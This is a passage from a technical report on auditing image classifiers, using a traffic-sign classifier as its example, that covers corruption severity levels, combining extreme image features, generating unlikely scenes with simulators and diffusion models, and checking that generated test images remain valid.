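| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6 | 5 |

Anyone can reproduce these settings and compare the results with published ones, but the severity numbers 1 to 5 mean little by themselves. Gaussian blur at severity 3, for example, is three times as wide in one column as in the other. Becker and colleagues compared original and altered images using three standard measures and found that the steps between severity levels are also uneven within a single benchmark. The settings also change with image size. For images up to 32 pixels wide, the strongest Gaussian blur in the code has σ = 1 instead of 6, which matters for a classifier that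 receives small cut-out images of signs.

ImageNet-C fits the corner-case grid badly. In its code, the brightness operation only brightens images and the contrast operation only reduces contrast, and the settings above include neither dark nor unusually sharp images. Chaining the operations would therefore reach only one of the eight corners, the one with bright, low-contrast, blurred images. This mismatch comes more from the benchmark's purpose than from a fault, since Hendrycks and Dietterich designed it to measure average performance across common corruptions.

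ImageNet-C's severity levels are sometimes too mild and sometimes too harsh. Hu and colleagues found that the benchmark exceeds human tolerance for brightness but does not reach it for defocus blur. Shen and colleagues divided their zero-to-one scale into 40 equal intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 ImageNet-C images. The benchmark covered 59 per cent of the intervals for brightness, 56 per cent for Gaussian blur and 33 per cent for motion blur. *SwordBench* (2026) uses ImageNet-C in its tests but leaves out severity 5 because the object is often impossible to make out.

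Field percentiles are the best starting point for the traffic-sign classifier because the auditor is asking about conditions that the ODD allows. Camera limits can extend the percentile range where the recordings have gaps, and a small reading experiment can show at which values the sign becomes illegible. Benchmark levels are worth adding if the auditor wants to compare the classifier with published models.

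### Order, clipping and cancellation

The combined effect of several operations can depend on their order. Suppose high contrast multiplies each pixel value by a = 1.6 and high brightness adds b = 60. If contrast comes first, a pixel value of 100 becomes 160 and then 220. If brightness comes first, it becomes 160 and then 256, which clipping reduces to 255. For a pixel value Y, the two orders give aY + b and aY + ab before clipping, a difference of b(a − 1), or 36 in this case.

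The difference disappears if the contrast operation scales pixel values around their mean, because adding b moves the mean by b too. The order of a Gaussian blur and a contrast change also doesn't matter, as long as no pixel needs clipping.

Testing every order would require many more tests. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues (2026) count 216 tests for three changes with six levels each, or 916 if every order is a separate test. In the running example, the total would rise from 162 to 474. Choosing one order and recording it is more sensible. The order in a camera is a good model, where the lens blurs the light, the sensor turns it into numbers, and the software then adjusts contrast and sharpness.

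Clipping between steps can destroy information that later steps need. Suppose a sign has digits at 200 on a background at 240, and the tester adds 64 and then halves the contrast with a = 0.5. Without clipping between the steps, the digits end at 132 and the background at 152. With clipping, both become 255 after the first step and 127.5 after the second, so the digits disappear. Each ImageNet-C operation clips its own output, so a tester who chains them also clips between steps. Unless the aim is to imitate an overexposed sensor, the program should keep the out-of-range values and clip once at the end.

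Even with a single clip, combining extreme contrast and brightness can erase the image. The driving benchmark that Arif and colleagues use has top settings of a = 3.0 for contrast and b = 100 for brightness. At these settings, a pixel of 52 becomes 256, so every pixel above 51 turns white. A sign with digits at 60 and a background at 200 becomes a blank white disc.

Extreme settings can also cancel each other's effect on brightness. Multiplying pixel values by a = 0.5 lowers mid-grey from 128 to 64, and adding 64 brings it back to 128. The test plan would list this image under low contrast and high brightness, but if its mean was originally 128, only its contrast has changed, so it is an edge case rather than a corner case.

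Reduced contrast and blur reinforce each other. Suppose the digits on a sign differ from the background by 160 levels out of 255 and their strokes are 4 pixels wide. A contrast multiplier of 0.1 reduces the difference to 16 levels, and a Gaussian blur with σ = 4 leaves about 38 per cent of the difference at that stroke width. Together they leave about 6 levels, which may make the sign illegible even if people could read it after either change alone. Measuring human thresholds for each change separately is therefore not enough to decide where the corners should lie.

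The practical rule is to measure each finished image and assign it to a level by the result, whatever the settings were.

### How often extremes coincide

If each low level is set at the 1st percentile and the features are independent, one image in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) is dark, flat and blurred at once. If the features are correlated, the share can be much larger. Suppose 30 per cent of the darkest 1 per cent of images are also among the flattest, and half of those are also among the most blurred. The share is then 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about one image in 670, which is 1,500 times as many. If the three extremes always occurred together, it would be one in 100. The same correlation makes other corners rarer. If dark images are nearly always blurred, images that are both dark and sharp may be rarer than one in a million.

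An auditor can check which joint extremes the real camera produces:

1. Collect images from the camera model that the system uses, with its normal processing switched on, covering the seasons, hours and weather in the ODD.
2. Measure μ, C and S/C² around each sign, and sort the images into the 27 cells of the brightness-contrast-sharpness grid.
3. Divide each cell's share of the images by the share that independence would predict. A ratio near 1 suggests that the extremes coincide only by chance, and a ratio of 1,500 would match the example above.
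4. For an empty cell, work out how common it could still be. After n independent images without a single case, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3/n.

With 100,000 images, that limit is about one in 33,000, so an empty cell doesn't prove that a combination never happens. Consecutive video frames of the same sign are nearly identical, so n should count separate encounters with a sign.

The auditor can try to fill the empty cells by photographing a real sign in a dark hall, dimming the lamps, putting a haze filter in front of the lens and moving the focus. As the light falls, a camera with automatic exposure may lengthen the exposure and amplify the signal. The images then keep an ordinary brightness but become noisier and, if anything moves, more blurred. They turn dark only when both adjustments reach their limits. Synthetic images made by subtracting a constant from a daylight photograph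 are dark but lack this noise, which the staged photographs include.

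## Producing images of unlikely scenes

Scenes have no measurable scale of extremes, unlike brightness, contrast and sharpness. An auditor who wants unusual scenes therefore has to list them, remove those that can't occur, and then find or make images of the rest.

### Listing the scenes

The usual approach is to split scenes into dimensions, such as place, weather, viewpoint, background colour and neighbouring objects. Each dimension has a short list of values, and a scene combines one value from each. The six scenes in the running example are a shortlist from a much larger set of such combinations.

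Software testers often draw the dimensions as a classification tree, a method that Klaus Grimm and Matthias Grochtmann developed in 1993. The dimensions are branches and the values are leaves, but a value can branch further. For example, "on a lorry" might split into box trailer, tanker and car transporter, which matter only when the sign is on a lorry. The method doesn't help with choosing the dimensions, and beginners tend to include too many.

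An ontology also records how things relate, for example that lorries carry loads and road crews move signs. From those two facts a program could derive a scene in which a sign lies on a flatbed lorry, even if nobody had listed it. Building an ontology takes far more work than drawing a tree, so it makes most sense for a company that will test many systems on the same roads.

The number of combinations grows quickly as dimensions are added. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) describes pictures of minivans by viewpoint (4 values), size (4), colour (13), weather (6) and background (15), which gives 18,720 kinds of picture. Each dimension includes a neutral value that leaves it uncontrolled, which is worth copying. The colour dimension would not suit traffic signs, because a sign's colour, unlike a minivan's, is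 part of what identifies it. The auditor should vary the colour of the lorry or the wall and leave the sign alone.

### Hazard guide words

The scenes people think of are mostly ones they have encountered. A hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry, helps them think of others. A team divides a system into parts, lists the parameters of each part, and pairs every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". Experts then work out what each pair could mean in practice.

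In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this to computer vision. They divided the path from the light source to the program's output into seven locations: light sources, the medium (the air, fog or water between things), single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. These locations have 52 parameters, which make 884 pairs with the 17 guide words. Experts spent a year on the pairs and produced 947 meaningful entries, since one pair can have several meanings. For example, "no" applied to an object's texture means a perfectly uniform surface, on which a program that compares two camera views can't find matching points.

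The guide words could have produced all five unlikely scenes in the running example, as well as others that the tester missed:

| What the guide word applies to | Guide word | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the sign | Where else | A sign on the back of a moving lorry |
| Direction the sign faces | Where else | A fallen sign on the verge |
| Medium | As well as | A sign standing in flood water |
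| Positions of several objects | In front of | A sign in front of a mural full of coloured discs |
| Reflectance of the ground | More | A sign beside an ice road |
| The sign itself | Part of | A sign half hidden by a branch |
| Light sources | As well as | A sign lit by headlamps and a neon shopfront |

A hazard list for all of computer vision is too long for any one task. Six experts went through the 947 entries for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. They kept 289, rejected 552 as irrelevant and could not decide on 106 from the test images alone. They then searched three standard test sets for the 289 hazards and found 34, 57 and 76, so even the best set covered about a quarter. The test sets largely lacked effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources at once.

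Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards cause errors. They marked the affected areas of the images and ran six stereo algorithms. Error rates in the marked areas were between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rates over whole images, though one test set lacked much of the reference data needed for a reliable figure. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) followed up with nine algorithms and found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. The checklist had more than 1,000 entries by the time of *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023). The evidence that hazards cause errors comes from measuring depth, so a sign classifier may be affected by only some of them.

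### Scenes proposed by language models

A language model can help list unlikely scenes. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) give one model a robot's requirements and descriptions of the robot and its surroundings. The model writes scenarios as structured text. A second, independent model critiques each scenario against domain criteria to help improve it, and a simulator then runs the scenario. Depending on the scores, the next round either stays close to a promising scenario or tries something new. Everything runs on a laptop, so a company can keep its system descriptions private.

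Hodge and colleagues report finding more edge cases than baseline methods did, but their scenarios are layouts of obstacles, waypoints and goals, not photographs. An auditor of a sign classifier could borrow the proposing and criticising steps, with the ODD as input and "could this happen on our roads?" as one of the criteria. It would still be worth spending an afternoon on the guide words, because a language model is trained on text and so probably produces odd scenes that people write about more often than dull ones, such as a sign half covered by a branch.

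### Unlikely or impossible

Multiplying dimensions also produces scenes that can't exist. Suppose the auditor combines the six scenes of the running example with four seasons and four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog and snowfall), which gives 96 combinations. Two rules remove the obvious nonsense:

place = ice road ⇒ season = winter

weather = snowfall ⇒ season ≠ summer

The ice-road rule removes 12 combinations and the snowfall rule another 5, leaving 79. Test-design programs accept rules in this form and skip every combination that breaks one.

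Each rule is a claim about the world and may be wrong. Snow falls in summer on high mountain passes, so the rule against summer snowfall suits a Dutch fleet but not a Swiss one. A rule against sun and rain together would exclude scenes with a real cause of glare. A sensible test is whether someone can explain how the scene could occur. For example, a sign could be standing in flood water because a river has risen, but nobody could explain a dry road under flood water.

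Some possible scenes also have to be removed. If the ODD excludes heavy rain at night, scenes that combine the two belong on a separate list, with the reason, because the ODD may change later. Scenes that hide what identifies the correct class are also useless. A fallen sign lying face down, for example, shows only grey metal. Metzen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing only dimensions that should leave the class of every image unambiguous.

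Features need rules as well, because no image can combine certain levels of brightness and contrast.

### When the background misleads

A classifier can fail on an ordinary object in an unusual place because training rewards any cue that predicts the class, including the background. If nearly every cow in the training data stands on grass, the classifier learns to treat grass as evidence for "cow". Sara Beery and two colleagues gave the best-known example in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018): a classifier that recognises cows in common settings may fail on a cow on a beach.

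Their experiments used camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Each camera has one background, so a researcher can train on some locations and test on others. Recognition at new locations was poor, and it was worse for classifiers, which label the whole image, than for detectors, which first find the animal. *WildIng* (2026) pairs pictures from these experiments, taken in the south-western United States, with pictures from the Serengeti to test how well a model performs when the continent changes.

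How much the background matters depends heavily on the classifier. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compares OpenCLIP, which matches images with text, and a diffusion classifier on images with altered backgrounds. The diffusion classifier uses an image generator to try to reconstruct the image under each class name, then chooses the class with the smallest error. Altering the background's colour cut the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4 to 76.8 per cent, and altering its texture cut it to 72.4 per cent. OpenCLIP scored 92.0 per cent with altered colour and 90.1 per cent with altered texture. With no background, OpenCLIP scored 97.1 per cent, about the same as on the unaltered images, while the diffusion classifier scored 81.3 per cent.

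An auditor therefore can't assume that a sign on a lorry will cause errors just because cows on beaches did in 2018, or that newer classifiers no longer make such errors.

### Where the images come from

Photographs are the most realistic source and the hardest to control. Some collections already have scene labels. ImageNet-X, which Metzen and colleagues cite, adds sixteen human annotations, such as pose, background and lighting, to every validation image of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But labelling is slow, and the number of photographs needed to cover every combination grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a handful of scenes, the auditor can take the photographs instead. Laying a sign on a verge takes ten minutes, but photographing one beside an ice road may mean waiting for winter.

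Pasting is cheaper. The tester cuts a sign out of one photograph and places it in another, using a mask α that is 1 on the sign, 0 elsewhere and in between along the edge:

I = αF + (1 − α)B

Here F is the picture with the sign, B is the new background and I is the result. The label is certain because someone has already identified the real sign. The main weakness is the lighting, since a sign photographed at noon keeps its noon lighting in a dusk scene and casts no shadow on the lorry. The pasted sign may also have a visible seam. A classifier could fail because of the seam rather than the unlikely scene, so the tester should also paste signs into ordinary roadside backgrounds. If accuracy drops there too, the pasting is causing errors.

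A simulator gives the most control. *A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, because staging dangerous situations on real roads would put people at risk. CARLA has settings for sun angle, cloud, rain, fog and puddles, and supplies the correct labels with each picture. One person drove while seeing only the output of a deliberately undertrained network, which coloured each pixel by category, such as road, pedestrian or vehicle. A second person watched the normal picture and took over when the driver was about to miss something. This happened every 3.34 kilometres on average, and each time the system saved the last three seconds of driving as a corner case.

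Retraining with these scenes raised the network's overlap score for pedestrians in critical situations from 0.46 to 0.57. Training data with about as many pedestrian pixels, but without the saved scenes, gave 0.54. The saved scenes therefore helped more than extra pedestrians alone, at least in CARLA, which also produced all the test images. To produce images for a sign classifier, a simulator would need a 3D model of every scene, and a standard driving map is unlikely to include an ice road.

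A text-to-image model can produce a scene from just a sentence, such as "a road sign standing in flood water", even if the things in it never appeared together in the model's training pictures. It may leave out part of the request or draw a digit wrongly, so someone has to check the images.

| Source | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected or staged photographs | Low | Highest | High for each rare scene |
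| Pasting signs into backgrounds | High for sign and place, low for light | Real parts, but mismatched light and edges | Low once the signs are cut out |
| Simulator | Highest, including light and camera | As good as its 3D models | High for each new scene, then almost nothing per image |
| Text-to-image model | Moderate | Often photographic, sometimes wrong in detail | Low per image, plus checking |

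For the running example, pasting is the best main source of images. The classes differ by a few small digits, which a generator could garble, and it is easy to photograph every type of sign once. The backgrounds can be photographs or generated pictures without a sign in them. A small set of staged photographs of each unlikely scene would show whether the pasted images give similar results to real ones.

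### PromptAttack step by step

A text-to-image model can produce the whole picture when the object carries no digits, as with minivans. PromptAttack, a method by Metzen and colleagues, uses such a model to search for kinds of pictures that a classifier gets wrong. They call each kind a subgroup, which corresponds to a combination in the running example.

1. The tester writes the ODD as a product of dimensions, Z = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ. A subgroup z is one value from each.
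2. The tester selects subgroups, either all of them or a covering array that includes every combination of values for any three dimensions.
3. A template turns each subgroup into a prompt. For minivans it is "{viewpoint} view of {size} {color} (minivan:1.5) in front of {weather} {background}". The 1.5 is a weight that makes the generator pay more attention to the word "minivan".
4. The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, makes 16 images per prompt.
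5. The classifier scores every image. The loss for an image xᵢ is 1 − f(y | xᵢ), where f(y | xᵢ) is the score for the intended class y.
6. The program ranks the subgroups by the median of their 16 losses, with the highest first.

In principle, the risk of a subgroup is the classifier's expected loss minus the loss that even a perfect classifier would suffer:

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

Nobody can calculate R_B(z), but it is close to zero if every image clearly shows its class. That leaves the estimate

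R(z) ≈ median of 1 − f(y | xᵢ) over the 16 images

To look for confusion with one particular wrong class, the tester replaces the loss with the score for that class.

Metzen and colleagues chose the median loss because a few badly drawn images can distort a mean. However, the median can hide frequent failures. If 7 of the 16 images have a loss of 0.99 and the other 9 have a loss of 0.01, the mean is 0.44 but the median is 0.01, so a subgroup on which the classifier fails nearly half the time ranks near the bottom. An auditor should therefore record the share of wrong answers alongside the median.

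Naming the subgroup in the prompt greatly improves coverage. Metzen and colleagues divided cars into 100 subgroups by colour, background and type, and generated 40,000 images in two ways. With the plain prompt "An image of a car.", at least one subgroup made up less than 0.01 per cent of the images. When the prompts named each subgroup, every one made up at least 0.5 per cent, half of an equal share. CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, assigned the images to subgroups, and its assignment matched the prompt for about 89 per cent of the images.

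### A test with planted errors

To test the ranking, the tester needs a classifier whose errors are already known. Metzen and colleagues built one from CLIP without any training (a zero-shot classifier). The classifier compares an image with the texts "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck" and picks the closer match.

They then planted errors in the classifier. To make it fail on red vans in forests, for example, they wrote one text for the colour, one for the background and one for the type, and used the lowest of the image's similarities to the three texts as an extra score in favour of "truck". An image of a car has to match all three texts to get a high extra score, so the error mostly affects the chosen subgroup. They did this for 20 of the 100 subgroups, one at a time, and recorded where PromptAttack ranked the subgroup with the planted error.

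With 16 images per subgroup, the ranking was almost as good as it could get. Five denoising steps were enough, though the images looked worse than with twenty. Weighting the word "car" at 1.5 worked better than 1.0, but higher weights spoiled the images. The version of the generator mattered most. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did far better than the newer 2.0 and 2.1 base models, in which the colour of the car leaked into the background. A newer generator isn't necessarily a better testing tool, and planted errors are an easy way to compare two generators before a real audit.

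### Orange minivans in the snow

Metzen and colleagues then tested five ImageNet classifiers on minivans. The covering array reduced the 18,720 subgroups to 1,230, for a total of 19,680 images. For three of the five classifiers, the subgroup most easily mistaken for a snowplow was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest.

An older network, VGG16, misclassified 25 per cent of these images as snowplows. A newer one, ConvNeXt-B, did so for 1 per cent and, according to ICCV Daily (2023), classified 99 per cent correctly. Both networks were tested on the same images, so flaws in the images can't explain most of VGG16's errors.

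The failure required a combination of conditions. A third network, ViT-B/16, labelled the minivans consistently when only one of size, colour, weather and background changed from the baseline. When all of them changed at once, it called 300 of 1,000 images snowplows. In an analysis of variance across the subgroups, combinations of at least three dimensions were needed to explain most of the variation in the snowplow score. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans are, more often stand in front of snowy forests, and have ploughs that aren't visible from behind. Each clue is weak, but the classifier goes wrong when they all point to a snowplow.

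They also collected 16 real photographs that fitted the description by searching a large web collection and sorting the results by hand. VGG16 classified 8 as snowplows, which confirms that the weakness also affects real photographs. ConvNeXt-B classified 6 as snowplows, even though it had got nearly every generated image right. Sixteen photographs are too few for a precise rate (6 out of 16 is compatible with anything from about 15 to 65 per cent), but even 15 per cent is far above 1 per cent. PromptAttack's results are therefore more convincing when it finds a failure than when it finds none.

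Prompts also limit what a tester can generate, because some scenes are hard to put into words, such as a sign that overlaps a lorry's number plate at a particular angle. If the generator can't draw a subgroup, the tester won't find the classifier's errors on it.

### Diffusion tools since PromptAttack

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, a program adds noise to pictures step by step, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. Much of the later work guides these steps with something more exact than text.

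ControlNet, a widely used add-on, is a second network that gives the image generator extra guidance, such as a map of where the road, cars and buildings should be. An auditor could draw a sign exactly where it should overlap a number plate, which avoids much of the difficulty of describing the layout in words. However, ControlNet is trained on pairs of pictures and maps, so it works best for arrangements similar to those in its training data.

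*SeFaR* (2026) cites two other projects, both from 2025, that work on the range of changes. CNS-Bench is a benchmark for classifiers under continuously varying disturbances, and DILLEMA combines a diffusion model with a language model to produce altered versions of images. Continuous changes would suit a corner-case grid because they could give weather or flooding low, nominal and high levels.

Weißl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, turn ControlNet around. Their tool, HyNeA, doesn't start from a description of the picture. It starts from the wrong answer that the tester wants to provoke. For a generated picture X₀ and a target class t, it adjusts the add-on network to reduce the sum

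distance(X, X₀) + cross-entropy(f(X), t)

The distance term keeps the new picture X close to the original, and the cross-entropy term falls as the classifier's score for t rises. HyNeA runs this optimization separately for each picture and stops when the classifier's answer changes. It needs no training set of failures, but it does need the classifier's internal weights to calculate how changing the picture would alter the output, so an auditor who can only send images and receive answers can't use it.

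Weißl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which also searches for images that change a model's answer, and with GIFTbench, which alters a diffusion model's latent vectors by trial and error. They tested an image classifier on ten ImageNet classes, a facial-attribute classifier on CelebA's celebrity portraits, and an object detector on street scenes from the KITTI dataset and Munich. The table gives the ImageNet results.

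| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that changed the answer | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| New answer outside the original top two | 0% | 52% | 84% |
| Classifier runs per picture | 25 | 2,498 | 700 |
| Seconds per picture | 94 | 109 | 206 |

HyNeA also changed the answer every time on the other two tasks. On CelebA it took about four times as long as Mimicry, which changed the answer in only 1 per cent of cases. People judged that 79 per cent of HyNeA's ImageNet pictures still showed the original object, compared with 29 per cent of Mimicry's and 46 per cent of GIFTbench's.

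HyNeA keeps altering a picture until the classifier gets it wrong, so the 100 per cent is the success rate of the search and is little guide to how often the classifier would fail in use. A tester can ask HyNeA for a 30 sign that the classifier reads as an 80, but cannot specify the scene, such as a sign beside an ice road. HyNeA therefore belongs with the decision-boundary tools. For unlikely scenes, its main use would be as a second stage, starting from a picture of the ice road that someone has already made.

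### Joining extreme features to a scene

One process produces the scenes and another produces extreme levels of brightness, contrast and sharpness. Of the 162 combinations, 40 need both. The auditor can join the two in three ways.

The easiest method is to put the feature in the prompt, as in "a road sign on the back of a lorry at night". This changes much more than the brightness, because the generator learned from captioned photographs, and those with "night" in the caption differ from daytime ones in other ways. Street lamps and headlights are on, traffic is thinner, wet roads shine, and reflective signs glow. Photographers also prefer lit places and long exposures, so the picture may not be very dark. If the classifier fails, the auditor can't tell whether darkness, glare or the different street caused the failure. Starting from the same noise as a daytime image doesn't prevent this,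 because the new words alter every step that follows.

Conversely, a prompt meant to change the weather may change only the lighting. In the minivan experiment, the generator usually took "lightning" to mean a well-lit scene, so the pictures showed no storm. The weather dimension mixes scene content with image properties anyway, because fog lowers contrast and sharpness, and snow on the ground raises brightness.

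Processing the finished image is more exact. The tester makes the scene with nominal brightness, contrast and blur, then adjusts these features. The lorry, the sign and the angle stay the same, so any change in the classifier's answer comes from the adjustments. The result can look physically wrong, though. A darkened noon photograph lacks sensor noise and still has unlit lamps and hard shadows from the sun.

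Rendering avoids that inconsistency. In CARLA the sun's height runs from −90 (midnight) to 90 (midday), and lowering it darkens the scene and lengthens the shadows but leaves every object in place. Extreme conditions appear only if the tester sets them. Kowol and colleagues kept the sun between 20 and 90 and set rain and fog to zero, so all their training scenes had fair weather. Changing one setting also changes several image features at once. A low sun reduces brightness but can increase contrast, so the tester has to try several settings and measure each image to reach a chosen corner of the box.

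| Method | Does the scene stay the same? | Does the feature reach its level? | Is the light consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No | Only by chance | Usually |
| Processing | Yes | Yes, within the limits of clipping | No |
| Rendering | Yes | After some trial and error | Yes, as far as the simulator models it |

For the sign classifier, the tester should produce most of the variation by processing base images. With 20 base images for each of the six scenes, the tester has 120 pictures to make and check. Processing each one to all 27 combinations of feature levels gives 3,240 test images, 20 for each of the 162 combinations of scene and feature levels. Each set of 27 also contains the single-factor controls. With prompts, the tester would have to generate and check 3,240 pictures, each showing a different lorry.

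The tester has to measure the base images first, because images of unlikely scenes are seldom nominal. Snow may brighten the ice road well beyond the nominal level, and spray may already blur the sign on the lorry. The tester can correct brightness and contrast but can't restore lost sharpness, and so has to discard blurred base images.

The tester should paste the sign into the scene before processing the whole picture, so that the sign and its background are blurred and darkened equally. Blur softens the seam around the sign, but unsharp masking exaggerates it, so a classifier that fails only at high sharpness may be reacting to the seam. Testing the classifier on signs pasted into the ordinary scene and sharpened by the same amount would reveal this.

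Darkening an image doesn't reproduce the lamps and reflections of a real night. To test the classifier on these, the auditor can add a few dozen rendered or staged night pictures of each scene, as long as the auditor reports them separately from the darkened images.

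## Checking that a generated image is a fair test

A misclassified image counts against a classifier only if the image matches its intended label and shows conditions within the agreed test domain. Suppose a tester prompts a generator for a 30 speed limit sign in flood water and it produces an 80 sign. A classifier that labels the image "speed limit 80" is correct, but the test records a failure.

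In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an image valid if a human expert can confidently assign it to one of the classes. They check separately whether that class is the intended one. In this report, a valid test image must pass both checks and lie within the test domain. It need not look realistic, because people can recognise a dog in a picture that no camera would produce.

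Corner-case images are especially likely to fail these checks. Several extreme features together can make a sign illegible, and a generator is more likely to make mistakes in scenes that were rare in its training pictures.

### Five faults

| Fault | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The sign is no longer visible | People answer "can't tell", or their answers scatter over several classes | Show the finished image to several people |
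| The generator drew the wrong sign | People agree with one another, but on a different class | Ask for the class without revealing the intended one |
| The requested scene is missing | People name the right sign but the wrong scene | Ask which of the six scenes the image shows |
| The image contains artefacts, such as seams or half-melted digits | The classifier also fails on ordinary scenes made in the same way | Test ordinary scenes made by the same process |
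| The combination is physically impossible | Every part is recognisable, but nobody can explain how a camera could have taken the picture | Compare the image with the rules for possible scenes and the measured feature levels |

Some of these faults make the classifier look better than it is. If the generator leaves out the flood water, an easy roadside picture is recorded as a difficult scene, and a correct answer is wrongly counted as a success on that scene. Reviewers who check only the classifier's failures will miss this.

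Metzen and colleagues sort faulty pictures from text-to-image models in a similar way: those of the wrong class, those of the right class but the wrong subgroup, and those unlike anything in the real data. Their median score limits the effect of a few bad pictures, but a tester who wants a failure rate has to find those pictures.

### When a change preserves the label

Testers often avoid relabelling processed images by relying on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's outputs for related inputs should compare. Someone testing a sine function may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3. For a classifier f, an image x with label y and a change T such as darkening, the usual relation is

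f(T(x)) = y

Arif and colleagues apply the relation to a whole test set and record the share of altered images for which it holds.

The relation is a fair test only if T does not change the true label. Mirroring an image turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, so the correct label changes. Other changes are harmless unless they are too strong. Riccio and Tonella found that DeepXplore's "light" operation, which raises or lowers all pixel values, had turned some images almost completely white or black. They note that some tools limit each change but not the total, so small permitted changes can add up to an unreadable image.

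The same is true of combined changes, such as reduced contrast with blur, so the tester has to recheck the label at each corner.

A weaker relation, f(T(x)) = f(x), requires the classifier to give the same answer for the transformed image as for the original. Checking it needs no label, but it also holds when the classifier gives the same wrong answer for both. Images made entirely by a text-to-image model have no original to compare with, so their label comes only from the prompt.

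### Asking people

Blind labelling is the most direct check. For the traffic-sign classifier it could work as follows:

1. Mix images from all combinations, including those that the classifier got right, and remove the file names, prompts and classifier answers.
2. Ask each labeller to choose the sign from the full list of classes, with "can't tell" and "no sign" as extra options, and then to choose the scene.
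3. Show each image to five people at the size that the classifier receives. Nobody should see two versions of the same base image, because someone who has seen the clear version may "read" the dark one from memory.
4. Include a few very easy images and discard the answers of anyone who gets them wrong.
5. Accept the label if at least four of the five people name the intended class.

The threshold determines how legible a sign must be to pass. If each of the five people independently has a 90 per cent chance of reading the sign correctly, at least four will succeed about 92 per cent of the time. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the image will pass about 19 per cent of the time. Requiring all five to succeed would reject about 41 per cent of the signs that each person has a 90 per cent chance of reading.

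The wording of the question matters too. The two assessors in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* saw no details of each image's origin, but they saw its source class and had to say whether the image was a valid example of it. Someone told that a blurred sign is a 30 may well see a 30. Riccio and Tonella asked people to choose from all ten digits or "not a handwritten digit", which gives less of a hint.

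Researchers often report agreement between two labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each labeller calls 80 per cent of images valid, the two will agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) obtained the same value in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* after training their labellers for about three hours. The images were photographs of Korean power-line equipment to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. The labellers could spot distorted equipment and invented objects but could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked, so company experts reviewed every image the labellers had passed. For the same reason, an auditor may need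 someone who knows the country's signs.

Their written criteria would need to change for a corner-case test. They list significant blurriness and extreme colour changes as grounds for rejection, which would remove many of the images the tester set out to make. For the sign classifier, blur should be grounds for rejection only if people can't read the sign.

### How often generators get it wrong

Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs. The intended class was always "5" for the digits and house numbers and "pizza" for ImageNet. Each tool altered or generated images until the classifier gave a different answer, producing 100 images for each of the two number tasks and 20 for ImageNet. Two people from a pool of 220 judged each image, and the researchers dropped an image if the two disagreed about its validity. In the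 table, the first figure is the share of images that people recognised as belonging to the task, and the second is the share of those recognised images that still showed the intended class.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding slight noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
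| SINVAD | A latent vector | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | The inner layers of a generator | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | Curves that describe the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

SINVAD's house numbers are the clearest warning for anyone testing traffic-sign classifiers. People recognised 90 per cent of the images as house numbers, but only 9 per cent of those still showed a 5. In most cases, the classifier's output had apparently changed because the digit really had. Speed-limit signs also differ by a digit, so a generator could easily turn one valid sign into another.

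Dropping disputed images can also distort the result. The two people agreed on only ten of SINVAD's 20 ImageNet pictures, and they judged six of those valid. That gives the 60 per cent in the table, but the true share could be from 30 to 80 per cent, depending on the ten disputed pictures. Disputed images in a corner-case test are likely to be the hardest ones, so the tester should show them to more people instead of dropping them.

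The share of valid images varies widely in newer studies. In a crowd check for *DILLEMA* (2025), only 1 of 300 edited ImageNet pictures had lost its label. People agreed on only 13 of the edited driving scenes they checked for pedestrians, and in 11 of those (84.6 per cent) the pedestrians were still there. Ghobari and colleagues started with 7,623 weather-edited images, removed those on which the labellers disagreed, and found only 54.2 per cent of the rest valid. The small altered photographs from the car-spotting experiment by Hu and colleagues were valid in 80.7 per cent of cases.

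Much of this difference probably comes from how small a detail the edit has to preserve. An image of a pizza still shows a pizza after almost any edit, but a small change can remove a crack in an insulator. The digits on a distant sign are also easy to lose.

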